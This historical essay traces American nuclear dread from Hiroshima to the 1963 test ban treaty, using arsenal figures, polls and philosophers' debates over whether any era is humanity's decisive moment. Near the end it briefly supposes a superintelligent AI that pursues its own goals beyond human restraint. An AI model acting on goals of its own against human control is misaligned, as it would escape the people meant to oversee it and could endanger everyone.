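# The rise and fading of public nuclear dread, 1945 to 1963

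## The bomb, the arms race and the test ban, 1945 to 1963

Nuclear dread is a mix of expecting nuclear war, worrying about it and treating it as urgent. It took hold in the United States and elsewhere after American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and it came in waves until 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Public concern then fell sharply, above all in the United States, although the treaty did not remove any warheads and the world's total kept rising. Historians have argued for decades about why concern fell. The episode also bears on the newer question of why the public does or does not pay attention to existential risk from artificial intelligence (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential).

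### How the weapons work

A fission bomb, the "atomic bomb" of 1945, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks into two lighter pieces and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of those neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Past a certain size and density, called the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction multiplies until the lump blows itself apart, roughly a millionth of a second later. Most of the bomb's machinery serves to reach that state quickly. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons,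 and the Nagasaki bomb about 21 kilotons.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb to start fusion. Radiation from the fission explosion compresses and heats a separate package of heavy hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy and a flood of fast neutrons. In most designs those neutrons split uranium packed around the fuel, so these bombs also produce a very large fission explosion. Hydrogen bombs appealed to the military because they could be made much more powerful than fission bombs. A fission bomb of much more than half a megaton (a megaton is a million tons of TNT) needs so much uranium or plutonium that it is hard to keep from going critical too early. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can add more of it to make a bigger explosion.

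How much more powerful hydrogen bombs were than fission bombs depends on which bombs one compares. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the ratio at roughly 1,000 to 1. That is right for the largest American test, of 15 megatons, compared with the Hiroshima bomb, but it is too high as a general rule. A better guide is the American stockpile, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives year by year. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 weapons with a combined yield of 73 megatons. In 1957 it had 5,543 weapons with a combined yield of 17,546 megatons. The number of weapons had grown almost fivefold and their total yield about 240-fold, and the average weapon had some 200 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

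Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later comes down. Most of it is fragments of split atoms. If the fireball touches the ground, it also sucks up soil or coral, and the fragments stick to the grains. The heavier grains drop within hours or days along a downwind path that can run for hundreds of kilometres. Finer particles from a large explosion rise into the stratosphere and come down over months or years across much of the globe. Weapons tests in the Pacific or the Arctic therefore affected people who lived far away.

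Bombers needed hours to cross from one superpower to the other, and fighters could shoot them down. An intercontinental ballistic missile needed only about half an hour, and neither side had a defence that could reliably stop one. Its rocket burned for a few minutes, then the warhead coasted through space and fell to its target. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, define these missiles as having a range of about 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles (5,500 to 15,000 kilometres).

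Governments had no way to block an attack, so they relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker could not accept. The threat was believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to carry it out, and this pushed the United States to keep a large force ready at all times. Norris and Cochran estimate that about two-thirds of its operational long-range weapons were on alert during the Cold War. Missiles on alert could launch within minutes, and bombers could take off within about fifteen minutes. The air force loaded the alert bombers heavily to get as many bombs as possible into the air before Soviet weapons reached the runways. Soviet planners kept no long-range bombers on alert because they expected to have time to launch or disperse them. A drawback of keeping weapons on alert is that leaders have less time to find out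 that a warning is false.

### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

The first nuclear explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima, and on 9 August another struck Nagasaki. Estimates of the death toll by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

For the next four years the United States alone had the bomb, and for part of that time its government proposed to give it up on certain conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the world's uranium and every dangerous stage of nuclear work, with the right to inspect. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for cheating. Once the controls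 were working, the United States would destroy its bombs, of which it had nine in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up the veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, because the United States would not disarm on trust and the Soviet Union would not open its territory while the American monopoly lasted.

The Soviet Union tested its own fission bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South. American troops went in under the United Nations flag, and Chinese troops joined the North that autumn. It was the first large war fought by a country with nuclear weapons since 1945. The war ended in an armistice in July 1953 without a nuclear strike. Over those three years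 the American stockpile grew from 299 weapons to 1,169.

The first thermonuclear explosion took place on 1 November 1952 at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. The device, code-named Mike, yielded about 10 megatons, but no aircraft could have delivered it because it was the size of a small building and needed refrigerated liquid fuel. On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll, the United States tested a solid-fuel design that could become a usable bomb. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the accident made the public afraid of fallout.

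Sources disagree on when the Soviet Union matched the American hydrogen bomb. Vaynman and Williams say 1953, while other chronologies give November 1955. The device that Soviet scientists exploded in August 1953 contained fusion fuel but drew most of its roughly 400 kilotons from fission. In November 1955 they exploded a true two-stage weapon like the American one. The distinction meant little to the public in 1953, because the Soviet government had announced a hydrogen bomb and the American government had confirmed a thermonuclear test.

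### Sputnik, Berlin and Cuba

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, a metal sphere with a radio in it. The rocket alarmed American officials more than the satellite did, because it was a version of the intercontinental missile that Soviet engineers had first flown successfully that August, and it could carry a warhead to Chicago. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind, though it had more than eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which was slow to deploy the missile.

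The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates talks on stopping nuclear tests to 1955, when the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union met on the subject. The talks had achieved little by late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing while they negotiated in Geneva. This moratorium lasted almost three years and rested only on parallel announcements, without a treaty. France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in 1960.

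The pause in nuclear testing ended during a crisis over Berlin. West Berlin was an enclave inside communist East Germany, with American, British and French garrisons. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to sign a separate peace treaty that would give East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin. President Kennedy responded in July by enlarging the army and asking Congress for money for fallout shelters. On 13 August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later. In late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point for most of a day, and on 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped a 50-megaton weapon over the Arctic, which remains the largest man-made explosion.

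A year later, in October 1962, an American spy plane photographed launch sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba for medium-range and intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The American lead in long-range weapons helps to explain why Khrushchev took the risk. The Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and Norris and Cochran count 138 long-range Soviet bombers in 1962, with about 390 bombs between them. Missiles in Cuba would have added to that force cheaply and fast. Kennedy revealed the discovery on television on 22 October and announced a naval blockade. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

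### What the treaty of 1963 banned and what it left alone

Both leaders came out of the crisis more willing to reach an agreement, and a test ban was the closest to being settled. Inspection had been the obstacle. Other countries could detect explosions in the air, in space or in the sea from a distance, but the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The negotiators in Moscow that July avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

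The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* forbids a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Without the quoted phrase, a government might have called its weapon test civil engineering. Underground explosions remain legal unless they send radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that conducts them. In the National Archives' copy of the text, the preamble's aims on testing are to end all test explosions "for all time", through continued negotiations, and to stop radioactive substances from contaminating the environment.

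The treaty did much to reduce fallout but little to slow the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and most of the fallout stopped. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the open air for years. The treaty did not limit how many weapons a country could build, what kinds it could develop or where it could put them, and any party could withdraw on three months' notice.

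### What "growing arsenals" means

The American figures below are official. Those up to 1960 come from the U.S. Energy Department's 1993 release, and the later ones from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet and world figures are estimates by Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reprinted them as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

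| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 374 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 3,267 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 22,069 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | 33,977 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 | 39,903 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 | 70,481 |

The world column doesn't match the other two exactly because Norris and Kristensen used their own American estimates, which are higher than the official count in most of these years. This is why the table shows six warheads for the world in 1945 but only two for the United States. The Soviet numbers are even less certain. Moscow published almost nothing, and Norris and Cochran warn that even American agencies disagreed about Soviet forces. The overall trend is not in doubt, though. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives a later estimate of about 70,300 warheads for the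 1986 peak.

Whether the arsenals kept growing after 1963 depends on the arsenal and the measure. The number of American weapons rose by another 11 percent, peaked in 1967 and then gradually fell, and by 1986 it was 17 percent below its 1963 level. American explosive power had peaked earlier, at 20,491 megatons in 1960, and it fell by almost half the next year as the air force retired its heaviest hydrogen bombs. It recovered somewhat until 1964 and then declined for most of the next two decades, to about a third of its 1963 level by 1986. Production continued during these years. The Energy Department's 1993 release records at least 3,493 new weapons in 1964 and 3,519 in 1965, many of which replaced older ones.

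The Soviet arsenal grew without pause. It doubled between 1963 and 1967, overtook the American one in 1978, and by 1986 was more than ten times its 1963 size. The world total rose by 17 percent from 1963 to 1967, fell by 4 percent over the next two years as American cuts exceeded Soviet additions, and then climbed to roughly double the 1963 figure. The Soviet arsenal is the relevant one for an American's chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and it kept growing throughout the years in which Americans stopped worrying.

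## The belief that the nuclear age was humanity's decisive moment

Many people who wrote about the bomb in these years warned of a terrible war and also believed that their own generation would determine whether the human species had a future. This is a decisive-moment claim, meaning a claim that choices made in the speaker's own time will settle humanity's long-run future. People have made such claims in many centuries, and some philosophers take this as a reason to doubt anyone who makes one today. Whether the nuclear age supports that doubt depends on what its writers asserted, which varied.

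### Power, imminence and settlement

The most modest version of this belief is that human beings can now destroy on an unprecedented scale. A bolder version is that a catastrophe is likely soon. The boldest is that what people choose now will fix the future for good, either by ending it or by putting it on a course that later generations cannot change. Only the boldest version is strictly a belief in a decisive moment, but writers usually based it on the other two.

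The belief combines three claims: that governments have the power to ruin the world, that nuclear war is close, and that the present generation will settle humanity's long-run future. One can be true without making the others true. Governments can own enough bombs to ruin the world and never use them. A nuclear war could be close and still leave survivors who rebuild, in which case it would not settle the long-run future. A generation that faces only a small risk each year might still be the one that brings the weapons under lasting control. The claims also require different evidence. Anyone with access to the figures can check the first by counting warheads, while judging the second requires a forecast of how leaders will behave. Nobody can fully check the third, because it covers every century still to come.

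A prediction with a date is also easier to disprove than a conditional warning. A warning that disaster will come unless governments change course is wrong only if they don't change course and the disaster never happens, and if the warning has no date, the writer can always say that the disaster has not happened yet.

### Cousins, Einstein and Baruch

Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, published his editorial on 18 August 1945, twelve days after Hiroshima. Tobin (1946) noted in *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, a review for a Trotskyist journal, that the editorial had won acclaim across the country. According to a Kirkus Reviews piece of the same title, the response led Cousins to expand the editorial into a short book.

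In *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, Cousins (1945) argued that war comes from competitive habits that people can change, not from a fixed instinct. If people kept those habits, he warned, the next war would destroy the species. Earlier generations might have adapted slowly, but modern weapons and communications left no time for that, so any necessary change had to come "immediately". He called the remaining problem "a crisis in decision", since he was sure that people could change but unsure whether they would.

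His remedy was world government. He did not expect the American monopoly to last, because no country had ever kept a new weapon to itself, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. He also thought the promise of atomic energy was as large as the threat. It could end scarcity, and a comparable research effort might cure the major diseases, perhaps including old age.

Cousins made all three claims, but he presented the disaster as conditional and set no date for it. His claim that humanity had the power to exterminate itself was premature, because the few bombs the United States then had could destroy some cities but came nowhere near that. His description fits the arsenals of the later 1950s much better.

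Albert Einstein proposed the same remedy. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* quotes him in September 1945 calling world government "the only salvation for civilization and the human race". The following January, he argued that nobody can prevent war while sovereign states keep their own armaments. He repeated the case in *One World or None*, a collection of essays by atomic scientists and others that appeared early in 1946. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* puts its sales at more than 100,000 copies. The title implies that humanity's future would be settled one way or the other, but much of the book was technical. Its contributors described what one bomb would do to New York, explained why defences would fail and estimated how soon another country could build a bomb. They expected that to take years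 rather than decades, but they did not predict when war would come.

Einstein's most famous sentence on the subject comes from a telegram he sent to several hundred prominent Americans in May 1946, which Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023) quotes from the *New York Times*. He wrote that the atom's power "has changed everything save our modes of thinking", and that the world was therefore drifting toward catastrophe. He gave no date for the catastrophe and implied that people could prevent it by thinking differently. The sentence also appeared in the first fund appeal of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), which Einstein chaired. In a letter the next January, he told potential supporters that atomic power was the most revolutionary development since the discovery of fire, and that only the "aroused understanding" of the world's peoples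 could control it.

Baruch gave the claim its most official form on 14 June 1946, in the speech that introduced his plan to the United Nations. In Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they must choose "between the quick and the dead" (the living and the dead) and "elect World Peace or World Destruction". He added that failure would make every man "the slave of Fear". Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) judged that this prediction about feeling had come true, which is defensible at least up to 1963. His larger prediction held up less well, since the plan failed and neither world peace nor world destruction followed.

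Such language was already familiar. A week after Baruch spoke, The Spectator (1946) wrote that there had been "just room for one more great speech" on the subject. It asked for close study of the facts instead of more great speeches.

### Warnings after the Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb

*Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller 2018) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened, and even with its qualification, Russell's prediction is the most clearly wrong of all these statements.

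Russell was more careful a few years later. In December 1954 he gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls his most celebrated BBC broadcast. It became the basis of a joint statement with Einstein and nine other scientists, released on 9 July 1955. In Pugwash's copy of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signers ask whether people will "put an end to the human race" or renounce war. National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* reads this as leaving no less catastrophic alternative, but the manifesto's wording is milder. The signers are certain that a future world war would be nuclear, but say only that it might kill everyone. They note that no expert calls the worst results certain, and they don't say how likely a war is or when it might come. Their statement is about power and settlement, and it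 is conditional on war.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 stated that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima's (about 37 megatons) had become possible, and the Soviet Union tested a larger one in the Arctic in 1961. The manifesto also warned of extinction through fallout, but later estimates make it unlikely that fallout alone could kill everyone. Researchers now worry more about nuclear winter, first proposed in the 1980s, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sunlight that crops need.

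In *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers warned, without giving a date, that the bomb could end human life and that totalitarian rule could end any life worth living. He refused to treat survival as the only thing at stake. He thought treaties would not be enough without a moral and political change in the people who made them.

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years at most. Mueller cites this forecast as an example of alarm that events refuted. But Snow had described two alternatives, and he was certain of the explosions only if governments failed to agree on a test ban, the arms race sped up and more countries joined it. What happened fit neither alternative exactly. Three governments signed a partial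 ban, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing and China joined France as a new nuclear power. By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded outside a test. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and conventional explosives in some of the bombs had gone off, without a nuclear explosion. Snow was warning of an imminent disaster, and a disaster involving a few bombs would not necessarily decide humanity's future.

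Günther Anders, a philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, argued almost the opposite in "Theses for the Atomic Age", which appeared in English in 1962. He reasoned that since nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb, humanity will have the power to destroy itself for as long as it exists. The age that began at Hiroshima is therefore the last one, however long it continues. People have to prevent catastrophe every day, because they can never remove the danger for good. This argument rules out the hope of lasting safety that Cousins and the signers of the manifesto held out to their readers.

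| Statement | Main claim | Deadline | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins, 1945 | power, imminence, settlement | none, but change needed at once | world government |
| Einstein, 1946 | imminence, settlement | none | new thinking and world government |
| *One World or None*, 1946 | power, settlement | none for a war | international control |
| Baruch, 1946 | settlement | none | international control |
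| Russell, 1951 | imminence, settlement | end of the century | world government |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | power, settlement | none | renouncing war |
| Jaspers, 1958 | power, settlement | none | moral and political change |
| Snow, 1960 | imminence | ten years | arms limits, starting with a test ban |
| Anders, 1962 | power | none | prevention, day after day |

### The Doomsday Clock

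The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists from the wartime bomb project had founded in Chicago, put a clock face on its cover in June 1947. Midnight stood for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she liked how that looked. Afterward, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved them when he thought the underlying danger had changed.

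| Year | Minutes to midnight | Occasion | American warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 | first appearance | 13 |
| 1949 | 3 | first Soviet atomic test | 170 |
| 1953 | 2 | thermonuclear tests on both sides | 1,169 |
| 1960 | 7 | more contact and cooperation between the blocs | 18,638 |
| 1963 | 12 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,133 |

The Doomsday Clock recorded the opinion of one informed editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, on how well governments were managing a lasting danger. Between 1953 and 1963 he moved the hands ten minutes further from midnight, even though the American stockpile grew 24-fold. He also did not try to register each crisis. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight through the missile crisis of October 1962, which was over before a monthly magazine could respond. The clock did not measure the probability of war or what the public felt, although a clock at two minutes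 to midnight looks like a claim that the end is near.

### The argument from past claims

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the modern discussion its name. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects his remarks. In 1984 Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a period whose people have unusually great influence over the whole future. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He did not base this view on the threat of nuclear war, which he said in a 2015 talk was probably not one of the ways in which human history might soon end.

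Against claims like Parfit's, a sceptic can use the historical record in the following way:

1. Many people have sincerely thought that their own time was decisive.
2. They were mistaken.
3. Our grounds for thinking so about our time are of the same kind as theirs.

So we should discount our own sense of living at such a time.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill comes closest to making this argument, though he does not set it out in these steps. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he remarks that people have a poor record of judging which developments will matter and often overrate the dangers of new technology. His examples include trains, bicycles and nuclear power, but not nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the post, he names the Cold War as one of the times that may have been pivotal.

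He uses numbers to illustrate the role of past claims. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential of all is 1 in 100,000. If it really were, people would almost certainly see signs of it. But people in other centuries have seen such signs too. The early Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and those who fought the two world wars could all have made a good case for their own time. Suppose that such signs appear in only one ordinary century in a hundred. Then they are 100 times as likely in a truly decisive century as in an ordinary one, and seeing them raises the chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

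A single episode changes the result only a little. If the nuclear age counts as one more false alarm, so that two centuries in a hundred show misleading signs instead of one, the result falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The starting figure of 1 in 100,000 affects the result much more, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believed in 1945.

In the later paper MacAskill defends an even lower starting figure. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. He asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and we should each reason as if we were picked at random from all of them, the initial chance is one in a million trillion. He also calls the claim "fishy". If someone deals a shuffled pack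 in perfect order, we naturally conclude that nobody really shuffled it. Likewise, someone who concludes that he lives at the most important moment in history should first suspect his own reasoning.

Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford, objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this changes the subject. He points out that MacAskill's version assumes humanity will have an enormous future, whereas for Parfit the hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. A real possibility of an early end changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, a given person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000. That is still small, but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

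MacAskill had partly anticipated this in a note he added to his post in 2020. He accepted that his low starting figure holds only if civilisation lasts a very long time, and limited his conclusion to the joint claim that our time is the most influential and that a vast future lies ahead. This fixes the arithmetic, but because the argument now assumes a vast future, it cannot show that Cousins and Russell were unreasonable to fear there would be none.

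Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, answered MacAskill's post by proposing a starting assumption that favours early generations. MacAskill replied that Ord's method would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that its results depend heavily on which people are included in the comparison.

MacAskill's second argument does not need a starting figure. Knowledge has grown, so people today can do more good than people in 1600 or 1920 could, and their successors will probably do better still. The nuclear age offers some support, since nobody in 1955 could have planned for nuclear winter. Mogensen replies that earlier people influence everyone who comes after them. They look less influential in MacAskill's argument partly because he counts some of that influence, such as recruiting more altruists, as investment and excludes it.

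### Whether they believed it, and whether they were wrong

The statements above come from a few dozen prominent people, most of whom were promoting a cause. Einstein's warning helped to raise money, and Baruch's supported an American proposal. Cousins wrote openly that the danger "must be dramatized and kept in the forefront of public opinion", because he thought that only fear for their survival would make people change. These motives don't show insincerity, since people who believe the world is in danger will naturally campaign about it, but they make the strength of the language a poor guide to the strength of the belief. MacAskill admits to a similar worry about himself, that people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. Polls are needed to judge how many ordinary people shared the belief.

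Two views of the nuclear age give opposite answers about whether the writers were mistaken. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity entered its period of greatest risk with the Trinity test of July 1945. According to Mogensen's summary, Ord's main reason is that nuclear weapons made human activity, for the first time, a bigger threat to the species than natural disasters such as asteroids. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the early nuclear thinkers were wrong to believe that the world had changed so much. He argues that the Second World War had taught both superpowers enough that neither wanted a third. He quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who wrote in 1987 that the Soviet leaders had never thought it in their interest to overrun Western Europe, with or without a nuclear deterrent. In Mueller's view, the fear came from inferring "desperate intent from apparent capacity".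 He concludes that, after decades of predicted disasters that never happened, either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated.

Mueller and Ord disagree less than it seems. Mueller disputes the imminence claim, arguing that no one was likely to use the weapons, but he does not deny that they could kill enormous numbers of people. Ord does not say that extinction by nuclear war was ever likely. He puts that risk at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, out of a total existential risk of about one in six, and expects most of the danger to come from newer technologies, above all artificial intelligence. By his estimates, people at the time were right that a new kind of period had begun, but those who thought the end was probable greatly overestimated the risk.

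We cannot decide between the two from survival alone. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the odds of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 1 in 3,300, so the absence of war is strong evidence against a danger that great. At 1 percent a year, the odds would have been 46 percent, so its absence is hardly evidence against a risk that size. Survival is an even less reliable guide to the risk of a war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

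Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, shares some of Mueller's impatience with nuclear alarm and thinks the fear of proliferation in recent decades has been out of proportion to the threat. Even so, he writes that historians do not really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. They cannot even agree on what caused the First World War, which did happen and left millions of pages of documents. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, replied to Mueller more directly in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that near misses have been frequent enough to show the risk. Mueller's case is strongest against the fear of a deliberate Soviet attack and weaker against the fear of accidents or of crises that leaders lose control of, which can still start a war that nobody wants.

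The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. Even Mueller accepts that awareness of the danger led to better strategic and safety practices. This defence works for Snow, who asked for arms limits and got a partial test ban. It does little for Cousins, Baruch or Russell in 1951, who thought that only world government or international control could prevent destruction. Governments created neither, and eight decades later the destruction has not come. These writers were right about the power of the weapons, or soon would be, but they were wrong that only two outcomes were possible.

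### Whether present grounds resemble theirs

MacAskill cites Li Si, a minister in the Chinese state of Qin, as an example of how people overrate their own time. Li Si told his ruler that the chance to conquer the other states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The advice was rather good, since Qin unified China in 221 BC. But it rested on a recurring kind of political opportunity, whereas the fears of 1945 and 1955 began from a new physical fact. Any category that includes both Li Si and Russell is so broad that belonging to it shows very little.

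MacAskill's modern case is the view of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that whoever controls the first superintelligent AI, or the AI itself if nobody does, could determine the rest of history. He describes the support for this view as informal argument, without data or a well-understood mechanism. Like the nuclear writers' reasoning, it goes from what a technology could do to what will happen, and that step is where the nuclear writers went wrong. But bombs do nothing until people decide to launch them or make a mistake, and people have held back for eighty years. Such restraint would not help against a system that pursued its own goals. On the other hand, the bomb's power was demonstrated from the first day, while the power of a superintelligence was still a forecast when MacAskill wrote. The third premise is therefore partly true, and the true part supports doubt about how likely the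 disaster is more than doubt about how bad it could be.

MacAskill thinks the best argument that we live at an unusual time is the speed of economic growth, which applies equally to 1950 and the present. If the world economy grew at only 2 percent a year for 10,000 more years, it would reach 10 million trillion times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's therefore cannot last long, and dangerous inventions come faster while it does. This is a reason to think the few centuries around us are unusual, but it does not single out a decade. The nuclear writers could reasonably have made this argument about their own time, but mostly they made stronger claims.

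A history of public feeling can test the first premise directly. Polls, letters and behaviour show how many people believed they lived at a decisive time, how firmly they believed it, and whether the belief extended beyond a small group of writers. Such a history cannot test the second premise, which depends on arsenals, war plans, accidents and what leaders would have done if crises had gone slightly differently. It can test a narrow but important part of the third, which is whether people's sense of danger rose and fell with the danger itself. If it did not, a strong feeling of living at a decisive time is weak evidence that the time is decisive, and a feeling that the danger has passed is weak evidence that it has.

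## Expecting war, worrying about it and thinking about it: what the polls measured

Whether Americans' sense of danger rose and fell with the danger itself depends partly on what counts as a sense of danger. Nuclear dread covers at least five things. People can expect a war, worry about one, or name it as the country's most important problem, which is a common measure of salience (how prominent an issue is in people's minds). They can act on the threat, for example by joining a campaign or building a shelter. Writers and film-makers can also produce books and films about it, whether or not these frighten their audiences.

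A bad enough crisis can push all five up together, but a run of atomic-war films does not prove that the people watching them expected an atomic war. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter in a Sunday newspaper supplement, and in November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Yet the feeling that nuclear war was close had already peaked in 1982, as Powell (2023) points out in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*.

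How often people worry about nuclear war can also be unrelated to how likely they think it is. Powell describes a 1986 study in which Diamond and Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. How often the students worried about nuclear war did not correlate with how strongly they believed that annihilation was likely and that humanity would not survive. Frequent worriers were more interested than others in government and social issues, while those who expected annihilation were less interested. A single score for "nuclear anxiety" would have combined the two attitudes and hidden this difference.

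### Who expected a world war within five years

Expectation has the fullest record of the five. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, prints a Gallup series on whether Americans thought another world war was likely within five years. These are the main readings up to the Berlin crisis, in percent:

| Poll | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
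| March 1951 | 76 | 16 | 8 |
| December 1952 | 54 | 27 | 20 |
| April 1953 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| October 1953 | 56 | 27 | 18 |
| December 1954 | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| April 1957 | 35 | 49 | 17 |
| May 1959 | 23 | 53 | 24 |
| August 1959 | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| October 1959 | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| May 1960 | 34 | 47 | 19 |
| July 1960 | 47 | 39 | 15 |
| March 1961 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| September 1961 | 53 | 34 | 13 |

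The peak of 76 percent came while Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea. By August 1959 the share had fallen by three-quarters, although the American stockpile had grown many times over, so the number of warheads did not drive these answers. The share climbed again after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, dropped back over the winter, and reached 53 percent in September 1961, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall went up.

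The smaller movements deserve less trust because Gallup used at least three wordings over the years, according to Smith's notes. Between April and October 1953 the share expecting war rose by ten points, even though the Korean armistice came in July. The Soviet announcement of a hydrogen bomb that August may explain the rise, but a change in the question's wording could account for some of it. In the two months to October 1959 the "no" answers fell by 24 points, even though Khrushchev had just toured the United States as President Eisenhower's guest. More than a third of people had no opinion in the October poll, and the fall looks more like a quirk of the poll than a change of mood.

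### What moved the figures

Decades before he criticised nuclear alarm, Mueller (1979) tried to find out why expectations of war rose and fell. For *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, he collected results from about 200 times since 1944 that American pollsters had asked whether people expected a world war. The questions covered periods from six months to fifty years, or the respondent's lifetime.

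To measure events, Mueller borrowed scores from two sociologists, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They had gone through the front page of the *New York Times* for every day from January 1946 to December 1963 and scored each day separately for Western belligerence, Soviet belligerence, Western conciliation and Soviet conciliation. Articles with bigger and more prominent headlines counted for more. Mueller added up the scores for the ten days, one month, two months, four months and year before each poll. Because the longest period needed a full year of scores, his analysis starts in January 1947. It covers 160 poll results up to the end of 1963.

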